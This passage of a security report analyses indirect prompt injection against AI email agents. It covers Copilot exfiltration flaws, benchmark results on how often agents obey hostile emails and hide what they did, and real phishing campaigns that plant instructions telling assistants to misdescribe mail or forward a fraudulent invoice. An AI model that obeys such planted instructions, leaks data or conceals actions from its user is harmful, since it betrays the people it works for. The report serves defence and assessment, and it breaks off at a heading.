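All three began as EchoLeak had. An attacker sent an email, the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches each flaw to its exit and the date of its fix:

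- Copilot put private data into the address of an image, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server (CVE-2026-124115, fixed on 15 November).
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link that held private data, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link (CVE-2026-124132, fixed on 11 November).
- Copilot ran program code that sent private data directly to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501, fixed on 17 September).

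Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to fix the code flaw and 12 to 16 weeks to fix the other two. Antipov (2026) reported in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Microsoft scored the code flaw 8.6, up from an initial 7.4. The public scores of the other two were still unconfirmed in early December.

Assessing agents one session at a time could miss the flaw in generated files. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. Copilot itself only saved a document in the company's own storage, and a separate Microsoft service then sent the data out. An assessor checking only for an outbound channel might have judged the feature harmless. An assessor applying Meta's property C strictly would have flagged it, because saving a file changes state.

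The code flaw was in Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs for the user in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to limit what they can reach. Microsoft's documentation stated that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, as both Antipov and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* point out, but the researchers got data out anyway. Bhattarai and Vu recommend this kind of control, a boundary outside the model, and it failed because the software did not enforce its own rule. The failure doesn't refute their case, because engineers can repair a faulty sandbox and test the repair, which nobody can yet do for a model's susceptibility to hostile text. But an assessor should test such a boundary before relying on it, instead of trusting the documentation.

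Agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, a similar product, can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

Antipov adds that Cato found the weaknesses with help from other AI agents, which wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt under the researchers' direction. Attackers can use such agents too, so a defence that depends on outsiders finding flaws slowly is likely to weaken as the agents improve.

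### Closing one exit at a time

The table puts the cases side by side. A dash means that the accounts cited here give no date or score.

| Flaw | Way in | Way out | Reported | Fixed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image request relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (national database) |
| Zenity's replica | Email sent to the agent | The agent's own reply | – | Late April 2025 | – |
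| SearchLeak | Link that the user clicked | Image request relayed by Bing | – | By 15 June 2026 | 6.5 |
| ReLeak, image | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image request relayed by Bing | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | – |
| ReLeak, generated file | Email that Copilot retrieved | Link followed by background processing | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | – |
| ReLeak, code | Email that Copilot retrieved | Direct request from running code | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |

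The ReLeak dates suggest that Microsoft blocked the routes for sending data out one at a time, rather than stopping Copilot from obeying hostile email. All three chains relied on such email, so a fix for that would have ended them all on one day. Microsoft instead made three fixes on three dates, and the September fix left two routes open until November. Faisal also reports that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three chains. The researchers write that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

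Blocking the routes by which data can leave is still a reasonable response. An engineer can stop a particular service from forwarding a particular kind of request and check that the change works. Data then can't leave by that route, even if another attack on the model succeeds.

Stopping data from leaving is difficult because there are many exits, and new features keep adding more. Faisal observes that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability became another way for data to leave. None of these features was designed for sending messages, so a team building a document generator has little reason to think of it as a communication tool. The team that built the background processing probably had no reason to think about hostile email.

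Fixing one channel for data theft may also leave a similar one open. SearchLeak used Bing as a relay, and Varonis published the details in June 2026. Within about two months, Cato had reported another attack chain that sent data out through Bing and, unlike SearchLeak, needed no click. Antipov describes the two channels as analogous, but this does not establish that the same defect survived the June fix. Microsoft closed the second channel on 15 November, five months after Varonis publicised the first.

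In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak chain, Copilot's list of approved sites let through a request to one of Microsoft's own services, which then contacted the attacker. Varonis advises security teams to review such lists and to treat any approved site that will fetch an address supplied by a user as a possible route for leaking data. One of the most practical lessons of the four cases for organisations that build their own agents is that a list of trusted destinations is safe only if those destinations will not pass requests on to somewhere else.

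Customers of a hosted product like Copilot cannot make that change themselves, but they can reduce what a hijacked assistant can read. The Next Web suggests tightening access so that Copilot indexes less content, which would limit the damage from future flaws too. Many employees can open far more files than their work requires, and an assistant that searches with their permissions makes those files easy to find.

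Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would need either added controls around each agent or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. He compared current agents to "a person that does everything he reads". His former team's new findings, eighteen months later, contained no evidence that Copilot had such a design.

### Whether anyone used these flaws

There is no public evidence that an attacker used EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak against a real organisation. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, while SiliconANGLE (2025) reported only that Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation. For ReLeak, Cato said it knew of no affected customers but could not see into their systems.

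The official record is weak evidence that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" in its GCVE entry on 14 June 2025, three days after publication, when few organisations would have had time to investigate.

An investigation would also have been difficult. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email could tell Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The request for that image went to an approved Microsoft service and would have looked like normal traffic to the company's security staff. Office 365 for IT Pros makes a similar point about agents that answer email. Microsoft records what Copilot does, but an administrator would need to know what to look for, and one entry showing 500 customer records sent to a stranger could be lost among the legitimate ones. Microsoft can search its own servers, so its failure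 to find an attack is stronger evidence that none happened than a customer's failure would be, but weaker than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious traces.

Statistical forecasts are not a reliable guide to the danger from these flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate for SearchLeak, as reproduced by STAR Labs, was about 0.5 per cent in June 2026. The estimate for EchoLeak, as listed in GCVE, was about 7 per cent in November 2026. The EchoLeak figure does not reflect the present danger to Copilot customers, because Microsoft had repaired the only servers on which the flaw existed a year and a half earlier.

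Counting the published flaws would not show how common flaws are in deployed assistants. The named cases are a selection. GCVE (2025) also lists CVE-2025-59252, an October 2025 flaw that allowed information to leak from Copilot in Word and attracted much less attention. Researchers prefer to study popular products, and they publish the attacks that work. Microsoft also assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its hosted services even when customers have nothing to install. A competitor that repaired such flaws without announcing them would have fewer published flaws, even if its product were less secure.

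One successful demonstration is enough to show an assessor that an attack path exists, and these researchers found such paths through the products as Microsoft supplied them, with its filters switched on. Estimating how often a hostile email succeeds also requires a count of the attempts that failed.

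## Controlled tests of whether agents obey hostile messages

In a controlled test, researchers attack an agent many times and record both the failures and the successes. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates for recent models range from zero to 100 per cent. The models differ, but much of the variation comes from differences in the attacks, the agents' tools and the rules for counting a success.

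### Real email agents

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, carried out the experiment closest to Meta's Email-Bot, and have since revised it to cover newer models. Their attacker knows only the victim's email address. The attacker sends an email, and the victim's agent reads it while handling an ordinary request. The team counted a takeover only if one of these effects followed:

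- a particular private email arrived in the attacker's inbox;
- one of the victim's contacts received a phishing message from the victim's account;
- the agent gave its user a false statement that the attacker had chosen;
- the agent deleted particular emails or created at least ten unwanted drafts.

The researchers owned all the mailboxes and invented the private data in them. For the controlled part of the study, they built agents with four common software frameworks and six models. They ran 20 trials of each kind of takeover on each model, 480 in all, and the takeover succeeded in 353 (73.5 per cent). Takeovers succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5 per cent) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85 per cent). The rate for GPT-5.2 was 72.5 per cent. Attempts to steal a private email succeeded in 77 per cent of trials.

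The attack emails were tailored to the way email agents work. They misrepresented the situation so that the attacker's action looked like a necessary step in the user's task. For comparison, the team tried four stock injections from earlier research, which openly compete with the user's request and succeeded in only 4.6 to 8.1 per cent of trials. The best of several automated methods for improving an attack reached 33 per cent. A developer who had tested the same agents with stock attacks alone would have measured at most a ninth of the success rate that the tailored emails achieved.

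The second part of the study used 63 existing applications, which the team found by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. The only goal of the attack in this part was to steal a private email. The team tested every application with all six models on Gmail, and with GPT-5.2 on whichever of ten email services the application supported. The attack eventually succeeded in every combination.

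That 100 per cent is not directly comparable with the 73.5 per cent, because the team kept trying each application until an attack worked. The higher figure therefore counts applications that were attacked successfully at least once. In the Gmail tests, 378 takeovers took 696 attempts, a success rate of about 54 per cent per attempt, which is somewhat below the rate for the same goal in the controlled trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 2.4 attempts on average and DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 1.4, a difference of about one email.

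These are mostly applications that a small firm or an enthusiast might install, so the result does not measure the risk of a hosted assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose vendor adds its own filters. Wu and colleagues informed 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk, but the flaws were still unrepaired when the study came out.

The models rejected the false premise or refused outright in only 64 of the 127 failed trials in the controlled part. In another 12, the agent stopped to ask for confirmation or further authorisation. The other 51 had little to do with resistance, because the agent bungled the attacker's task, did something outside the definition of success, lacked a necessary tool or crashed. A more competent agent might have completed some of the bungled attacks.

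### Trusted senders and wider access

An agent's response also depends on where the hostile text seems to come from. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer and has access to files, email and program code. Its 120 cases are set in five kinds of workplace, including a law office and a finance department. Each case put hostile text in one of three places: a skill file, which gives the agent working instructions; an email from a trusted sender; or a web page. The agent encountered this text only after more than 40 turns of ordinary work. The researchers ran each case three times, took the majority outcome, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action.

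Attacks through skill files succeeded most often, at 69 per cent on average, followed by email at 61 per cent and web pages at 38 per cent. On OpenClaw, the email rate ranged from 45 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.1. The email figures are for messages that appear to come from someone the user trusts. The lower rate for web pages suggests that attacks in a stranger's email would succeed less often, although web pages differ from email in other ways. This is a problem for the version of Email-Bot that reads mail only from trusted senders, because the agent is more likely to follow a hostile message if it comes from a colleague's hijacked account.

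The results differed widely between kinds of harm, which the overall rates do not show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65 per cent of the cases that attempted this, but it never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action. GPT-5.1 did each of those in at least 60 per cent of the relevant cases. Sonnet's better overall rate of 40 per cent would do little to reassure an organisation worried mainly about customer records.

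Wei and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other agent frameworks. The email rate was 45 per cent on OpenClaw and 58 and 62.5 per cent on the other two. They concluded that safety depends on the combination of model and framework, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages for the other two frameworks fit 24 cases per route instead of 40, so the largest difference is between 15 of 24 cases and 18 of 40, which chance could easily produce.

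*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* provides better evidence for the same conclusion. It introduces SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 tasks. The researchers tested five models on each of three OpenClaw-style platforms, using the platforms' actual software. Overall attack success rates ranged from 20 to 70 per cent. In 100 of the tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file, email or document containing planted instructions. On the standard OpenClaw platform, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted instructions in 17 per cent of these tasks and GPT-5.4 in 61 per cent.

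One of the three platforms, SeClaw, has extra security built in. It cut GPT-5.4's rate on planted instructions from 61 to 26 per cent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the rate was 71 per cent on SeClaw and 58 per cent on OpenClaw, a difference at the edge of what chance could explain. The extra security therefore had no visible benefit for Gemini. An assessor can't assume that a model's test results on one platform hold on another.

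A further 146 SafeClawArena tasks tested whether credentials leaked through outgoing calls, stored files or logs. The researchers planted fake passwords and keys, each with a unique marker, and searched for the markers everywhere the agent could write. They replaced Gmail and other Google services with a simulation that recorded outgoing messages without sending them. Some tasks tested whether a credential went out with an email that the user had legitimately requested. Across all 146 tasks, the leak rate ranged from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on one platform to 68 per cent for GPT-5.4 on another.

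Such a leak need not involve a hostile instruction. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks that each begin with a harmless request to an agent operating a desktop computer. The danger comes either from something in the agent's environment, such as a scam email, or from the result of the task, as when the agent sends an outside recipient a document that turns out to contain confidential credentials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73 per cent of the tasks. Tests limited to planted commands would miss some of these failures, even though an organisation would lose the same data.

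### From fixed attacks to attackers who adapt

Much of the earlier research used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents work with simulated tools, including email, and encounter a fixed set of planted instructions meant to divert them. Attackers who adapt to their target have done far better than fixed test sets suggest. In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute reported that tailoring attacks to a particular model raised their success rate on AgentDojo tasks from 11 to 81 per cent. Around the same time, contestants in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge wrote hostile emails to a simulated assistant and revised them in response to its defences.

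AgentDojo is still used, including to compare designs that keep the three capabilities apart. But an AgentDojo score means little unless the attack is named. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), five attacks on the same undefended model had success rates from 3 to 55 per cent over 949 test cases. In 36 per cent of all cases, the most successful attack also left no sign in the agent's final reply, so the user would have had no reason to look further.

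Recurring public competitions have taken over part of AgentDojo's role. The security company Gray Swan ran the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user.

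In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A hostile marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data leaves the mailbox, but the user misses the deadline.

Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools, which include email agents, were more vulnerable overall than coding agents or agents that operated a screen. General ability was a poor guide to resistance, since a model's score on a hard science test correlated only weakly with its attack success rate, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running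 out of ideas.

The competition also suggests why fixed attack sets give misleading results. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked against Opus 4.5. A test set collected from weak models will therefore make a strong one look safer than it is. The rerun also gave some evidence of progress, since the attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16 per cent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

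Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, which offers cash prizes for finding flaws. Participants attack the software that developers use to run their agents, so the results should reflect deployed products more closely than those from scenarios with a prepared conversation.

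### What developers report about their newest models

Developers usually publish their own tests in a system card, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

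The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result but doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The scenarios tested browsing, so they were not a random sample of what an email agent meets. The Fable 5.1 card gives separate results for coding, computer use and browser use, but has no such section for email.

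How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.0 per cent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.1 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. It puts the figure for the browser at 31 per cent before safeguards. Safeguards had a similar effect in an older test, in which Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Opus 4.5 in its browser agent and measured a success rate of 8.0 per cent for the model alone and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. A company that buys access to the model and builds its own agent may not get those safeguards, so the figure for the model alone could be the relevant one.

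OpenAI and Google have disclosed less. VentureBeat compared the documents for several models and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection benchmark scores but did not break them down by kind of work or show the effect of repeated attacks. In its card for Gemini 3, Google said that the model resisted injection better than earlier ones but gave no absolute success rates. Both models date from late 2025. Without these figures, a buyer cannot rank the three companies from their own documents, though the omissions are not evidence that a model is weaker.

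The difference between the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 57.5 per cent that Wu and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not show that Anthropic has almost solved the problem, because the model, the attacks and the surrounding agent all differ between the two tests. Opus 5 may well resist the tailored emails far better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but only a test with those emails, or with new ones aimed at Opus 5, would show whether it does.

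### How to read a rate

Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example because so many people have tested it. The rates below all describe that one model.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | Attacks that succeeded | 2.5% |
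| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Attempts that succeeded | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | 1.4% |
| OS-Blind desktop tasks | Tasks in which at least one of three runs caused harm | 48% |

The first two rows come from the same attacks. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Almost all failed, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The first row is closer to what a single hostile message might achieve, while the second is more useful for assessing whether a determined attacker could succeed at all.

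The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted, and counting only the most promising ones raises it. In the competition, contestants could try an attack, watch the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Across all models, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used the rate for attempts.

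Benchmarks that repeat each test also differ in how many runs must succeed for the attack to count as successful. *CLAWSAFETY* requires at least two of three runs, while OS-Blind requires only one. If an attack has a 30 per cent chance of working in each run, independently of the others, it will meet the first rule 22 per cent of the time and the second 66 per cent of the time. This difference in rules can therefore explain part of the gap between two benchmarks' results.

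The reported success rate can also depend on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with more than 21,000 undefended runs, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6 per cent of the attacks as successful, while a fixed rule counted 15.4 per cent. A yes-or-no count may be the wrong measure for stolen data. When the SafeClawArena team moved Claude Opus 4.6 from OpenClaw to SeClaw, the share of data-flow tasks counted as successful attacks rose from 8 to 17 per cent, but the security score, which gives more weight to more valuable credentials, improved from 0.67 to 0.94 out of 1.

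### From one message to many

The attack success rate in a test usually describes one attempt, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each of *n* independent messages succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the earlier calculation for a filter that stops 99 per cent of hostile messages. At the 0.5 per cent rate recorded for Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds would be about 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

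Real attack attempts are rarely independent, because they face the same model with the same instructions and filters. An attack that has worked once is far more likely than an average one to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally succeeded against, at least half worked a second time, although only a small percentage of all attempts on those models had succeeded. Whether an attack succeeds depends largely on which message the attacker writes, and comparatively little on how the model happens to behave on a given run.

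Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1 per cent of possible messages always work on a particular agent and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of success. Sending 100 different messages picked at random raises the chance to 63 per cent, as in the formula. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better.

The formula also gives too high an estimate when agents differ. Suppose nine organisations have agents that never obey a hostile message, and a tenth has an agent that obeys 10 per cent of them. The average rate is 1 per cent. If each organisation receives 100 hostile messages, the tenth agent will almost certainly obey at least one and the others will obey none, so one organisation in ten suffers a theft. Applying the formula to the average rate would have predicted about six. The formula also overestimates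 the risk within a benchmark when some scenarios are easy to attack and others are almost impossible.

The published figures for repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 fit that pattern. In Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99 per cent for 100, which is much too high, presumably because almost every attack failed in some scenarios. Still, 100 attempts raised the attacker's chance of success more than thirteenfold, so a single-attempt rate badly understates the danger from someone who keeps trying.

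Contestants saw the agent's response to every attempt, so they could learn from each one. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant may get no reply and have to guess why an attack failed. But if anyone can buy the assistant, the attacker can test attacks on their own copy and send the victim only the message that worked.

### Applying a test to one organisation's agent

A low attack success rate in a test may not hold for another agent, because the rate depends on the model and its safeguards, the framework, the tools and the attacks. For an organisation that uses the same model with different software, the published rate is a rough starting point. Models can also rank differently from one test to another. The GPT-5 models were among the most resistant in the competition, but GPT-5.1 was the easiest to attack of the five models in *CLAWSAFETY*.

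Test attackers are also stronger than real ones in some ways and weaker in others. The competition let contestants read the earlier conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. But contestants could plant text in only one place and had no second turn to build on a partial success. The competition did not test an outsider who knows the company's suppliers and writes several messages over a month.

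The success rate of attacks also does not measure the damage they do. In the study of email agents, a hijacked agent could do only what its permissions allowed. Two organisations could run the same agent with the same 1 per cent rate, but one might give it access to a shared enquiries mailbox and the other to the chief executive's. A single successful attack would do far more damage to the second organisation.

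An organisation can reproduce much of this by testing its own setup with invented data and attacks written for that setup. The tests would give it a reasonable estimate of how often its agent obeys a hostile message of a certain quality. To estimate how often it will lose data, it also needs to know how many such messages arrive, which can only be measured in real deployments.

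## How common the combination is and how often it is attacked

How many agents have all three capabilities is a separate question from how often attackers send them hostile messages. It is possible that nearly every agent has the combination but few attackers try to exploit it. Most published figures on both questions come from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

### The combination in popular agents

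The security vendor Adversa AI scored 100 popular agents in ten classes and found all three capabilities in 98 of them, a widely reported figure (*The AI risk quadrant for agents*, 2026). The sample includes browser agents, coding tools and workflow software, so the figure describes agents in general, not just email agents. An agent that reads and sends email already has all three capabilities.

At least one of Adversa AI's 100 agent ratings seems to rest on documents alone, although SecurityWeek described the agents as "tested". *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks*, one of the 100 profiles, cites catalogued flaws, other people's research, Microsoft's documentation and press coverage, but describes no test by Adversa. Adversa counts the combination as complete in Copilot's default configuration, even though it notes that Copilot asks the user before sending email. Adversa's evidence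 that Copilot takes in untrusted content and has an outbound channel is mainly EchoLeak, a flaw Microsoft had fixed a year earlier.

The ReLeak findings later showed that Copilot still had ways to send data out, so the verdict was right even though its main evidence was out of date. Adversa also wrote in the profile that Copilot had no means of running code by default. That was wrong or soon became wrong, since running code was one of the three ways Cato found to send data out.

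Adversa scores each agent on its attack surface (how easily hostile text can reach and steer it), its blast radius (the damage a hijacked agent could do) and its defences. It adds penalty points to the attack surface for published flaws, which is why Copilot scores 5 on three scales that nominally end at 4. A product that researchers study closely will therefore tend to look worse than an equally weak one that they ignore.

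The overall score is harder to interpret. The special cases that Adversa AI describes fit this formula:

score = blast radius × (5 + attack surface × defences ÷ 7) ÷ (5 + attack surface)

The formula gives Copilot its published score of 4.56, based on a blast radius of 5.38, an attack surface of 5.72 and defences of 5 out of 15. Better defences and a larger blast radius both raise the score. Adversa explains that a higher score means the agent supports a greater appetite for risk. The score measures neither danger nor safety, though a buyer could easily misread it as either. The separate count of the three capabilities is easier to use.

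The assessment's independence is also doubtful. Adversa AI's press release, *AIRQ* (2026), calls it the first independent security rating for agents, although Adversa led the work and sells security services. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributed the assessment to "independent researchers". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, relied on that article for its note on the assessment. Adversa's press release lists the Alliance among the organisations whose people contributed to or reviewed the work, so the note may not be an independent opinion.

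Even so, a figure near 98 per cent is believable, because most general-purpose agents need to read outside material, use their owner's data and contact other services. But the figure counts products in their default configurations, so it doesn't show how many people use each product or how many organisations have removed a capability before letting staff use the product.

### Risky pairs of harmless add-ons

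An organisation can also create the combination itself by installing skills, the add-on packages that extend an agent. *When Safe Skills Collide* measured how often two individually harmless skills become risky together. It scanned the code and descriptions of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. It then checked for ten dangerous combinations of them.

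The scanner flagged 869 skills that had a dangerous combination on their own. The other 651 passed individually, but the scanner flagged 22 per cent of the 211,575 possible pairs among them.

That 22 per cent greatly overestimates the real risk. The researchers designed the scanner to miss as little as possible, so a skill's description could trigger it just by mentioning a capability. About 18 per cent of the matches for access to credentials were close to a negative word, which suggests that some descriptions were denying the capability. To correct for false alarms, the team sampled 200 flagged matches, 20 for each dangerous combination. Two language models assessed each match and a person made the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, the team estimated that 18 per cent of the matches were real risks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 27 per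 cent. On a further assumption about overlapping matches, about 4 per cent of all the pairs, or roughly 8,600, would be risky.

Three of the ten combinations bear directly on data theft:

| Combination | Capabilities | Flagged pairs | Upheld by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Reading files and sending data out | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Credential theft | Access to credentials and sending data out | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
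| "Lethal trifecta" | All three of these | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |

Every pair in the last row also belongs in the first two. If a quarter of the "lethal trifecta" pairs are real, that is about 1,750 pairs, or less than 1 per cent of the total. This estimate is based on a sample of only 20, which is compatible with anything from about 600 to 3,400 real pairs.

Because this definition of the "lethal trifecta" leaves out exposure to untrusted content, the result isn't comparable with Adversa's 98 per cent, which is based on all three capabilities. It is closer to a count of pairs of capabilities that become dangerous once a hostile message arrives, and an agent that reads email can receive one.

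The study counted possible pairs of skills, whether or not anyone had installed both. Users choose skills that suit their work, and one popular risky pair would matter far more than a thousand that nobody combines. The pair figure also leaves out the 57 per cent of skills that the scanner flagged individually. Someone who installed three skills at random from the sample would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one of these, though the scanner's false alarms inflate that figure too. For an organisation reviewing its own agents, single skills that can both read files and contact the internet may be a more common problem than risky pairs.

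The researchers also tested whether models would use the dangerous capabilities. In 27 trials with injected instructions, no model attempted the forbidden action, but 27 trials are too few to exclude a success rate of 10 per cent. But when asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to do so in all 39 trials on one set of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused each time the team repeated the test on it.

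In a further experiment, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. Six models from other companies complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with the risky pair installed. A risky pair lets an agent do more, but in this experiment it did not make the models more willing to comply. The number of risky pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed.

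### Hostile instructions in real email

Attackers have started to put instructions for AI assistants into real phishing emails. On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, the planted instructions could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

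Barracuda didn't state how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino mentions no assistant that followed the malicious instructions and no stolen data, so the report is evidence only of an attempt. The campaign wasn't entirely new, since Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July of the previous year.

This attack doesn't require an outbound channel or access to private data, because the assistant only has to mislead its user. The AB version of Email-Bot, which checks every message to a new recipient, would be as vulnerable to it as an unrestricted version. If the deception worked, the theft would happen later, when the employee opened the attachment. The victim's security staff would probably record the attack as ordinary phishing.

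In another example from Barracuda, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. Here too the attacker relied on an employee to send the money.

On 22 October, Sublime Security, another email security company, observed a campaign designed to make the agent itself act. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as the target company's chief executive or co-founder and offered a discount that was about to expire. They also planted instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to what appeared to be the company's own accounts-payable address. An invoice from the financial controller's account looks more credible than one from a stranger.

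Trent reports no case in which an agent forwarded the invoice or a payment was made. Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the planted text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it.

Many organisations would consider it safe to let an agent write to colleagues without approval while checking everything sent outside the company. This common restriction would protect private data, but it would not have stopped the message in this fraud, because the requested recipient was inside the company. The attacker wanted money rather than data, as in Dongol's example of the altered invoice.

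Only a small share of the hostile instructions in email seem to be attempts to steer an agent. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real mail tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious message as harmless. Such a message attacks the filter in front of the mailbox, and may work the same way whether or not the recipient has an agent.

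Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" for attempts to fool a filter and "direct" for attempts to make an agent act. Most other researchers would call both indirect, because in both the attacker plants text for somebody else's model to read. A Sublime count of "indirect" injections covers attempts to fool filters, not attacks on agents.

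Criminals can also buy tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) found sellers advertising software that generates hostile emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The advertisements do not show that the products work, and Proofpoint's researchers doubted whether an agent would process the planted text in one of the sample PDFs as its maker intended. They had not seen attackers use such methods regularly or on a large scale, and they attributed most reporting on the subject to research and speculation. Their conclusion is more credible because Proofpoint sells email security and would gain from a more alarming one. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described the situation in the same way.

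### What detection figures count

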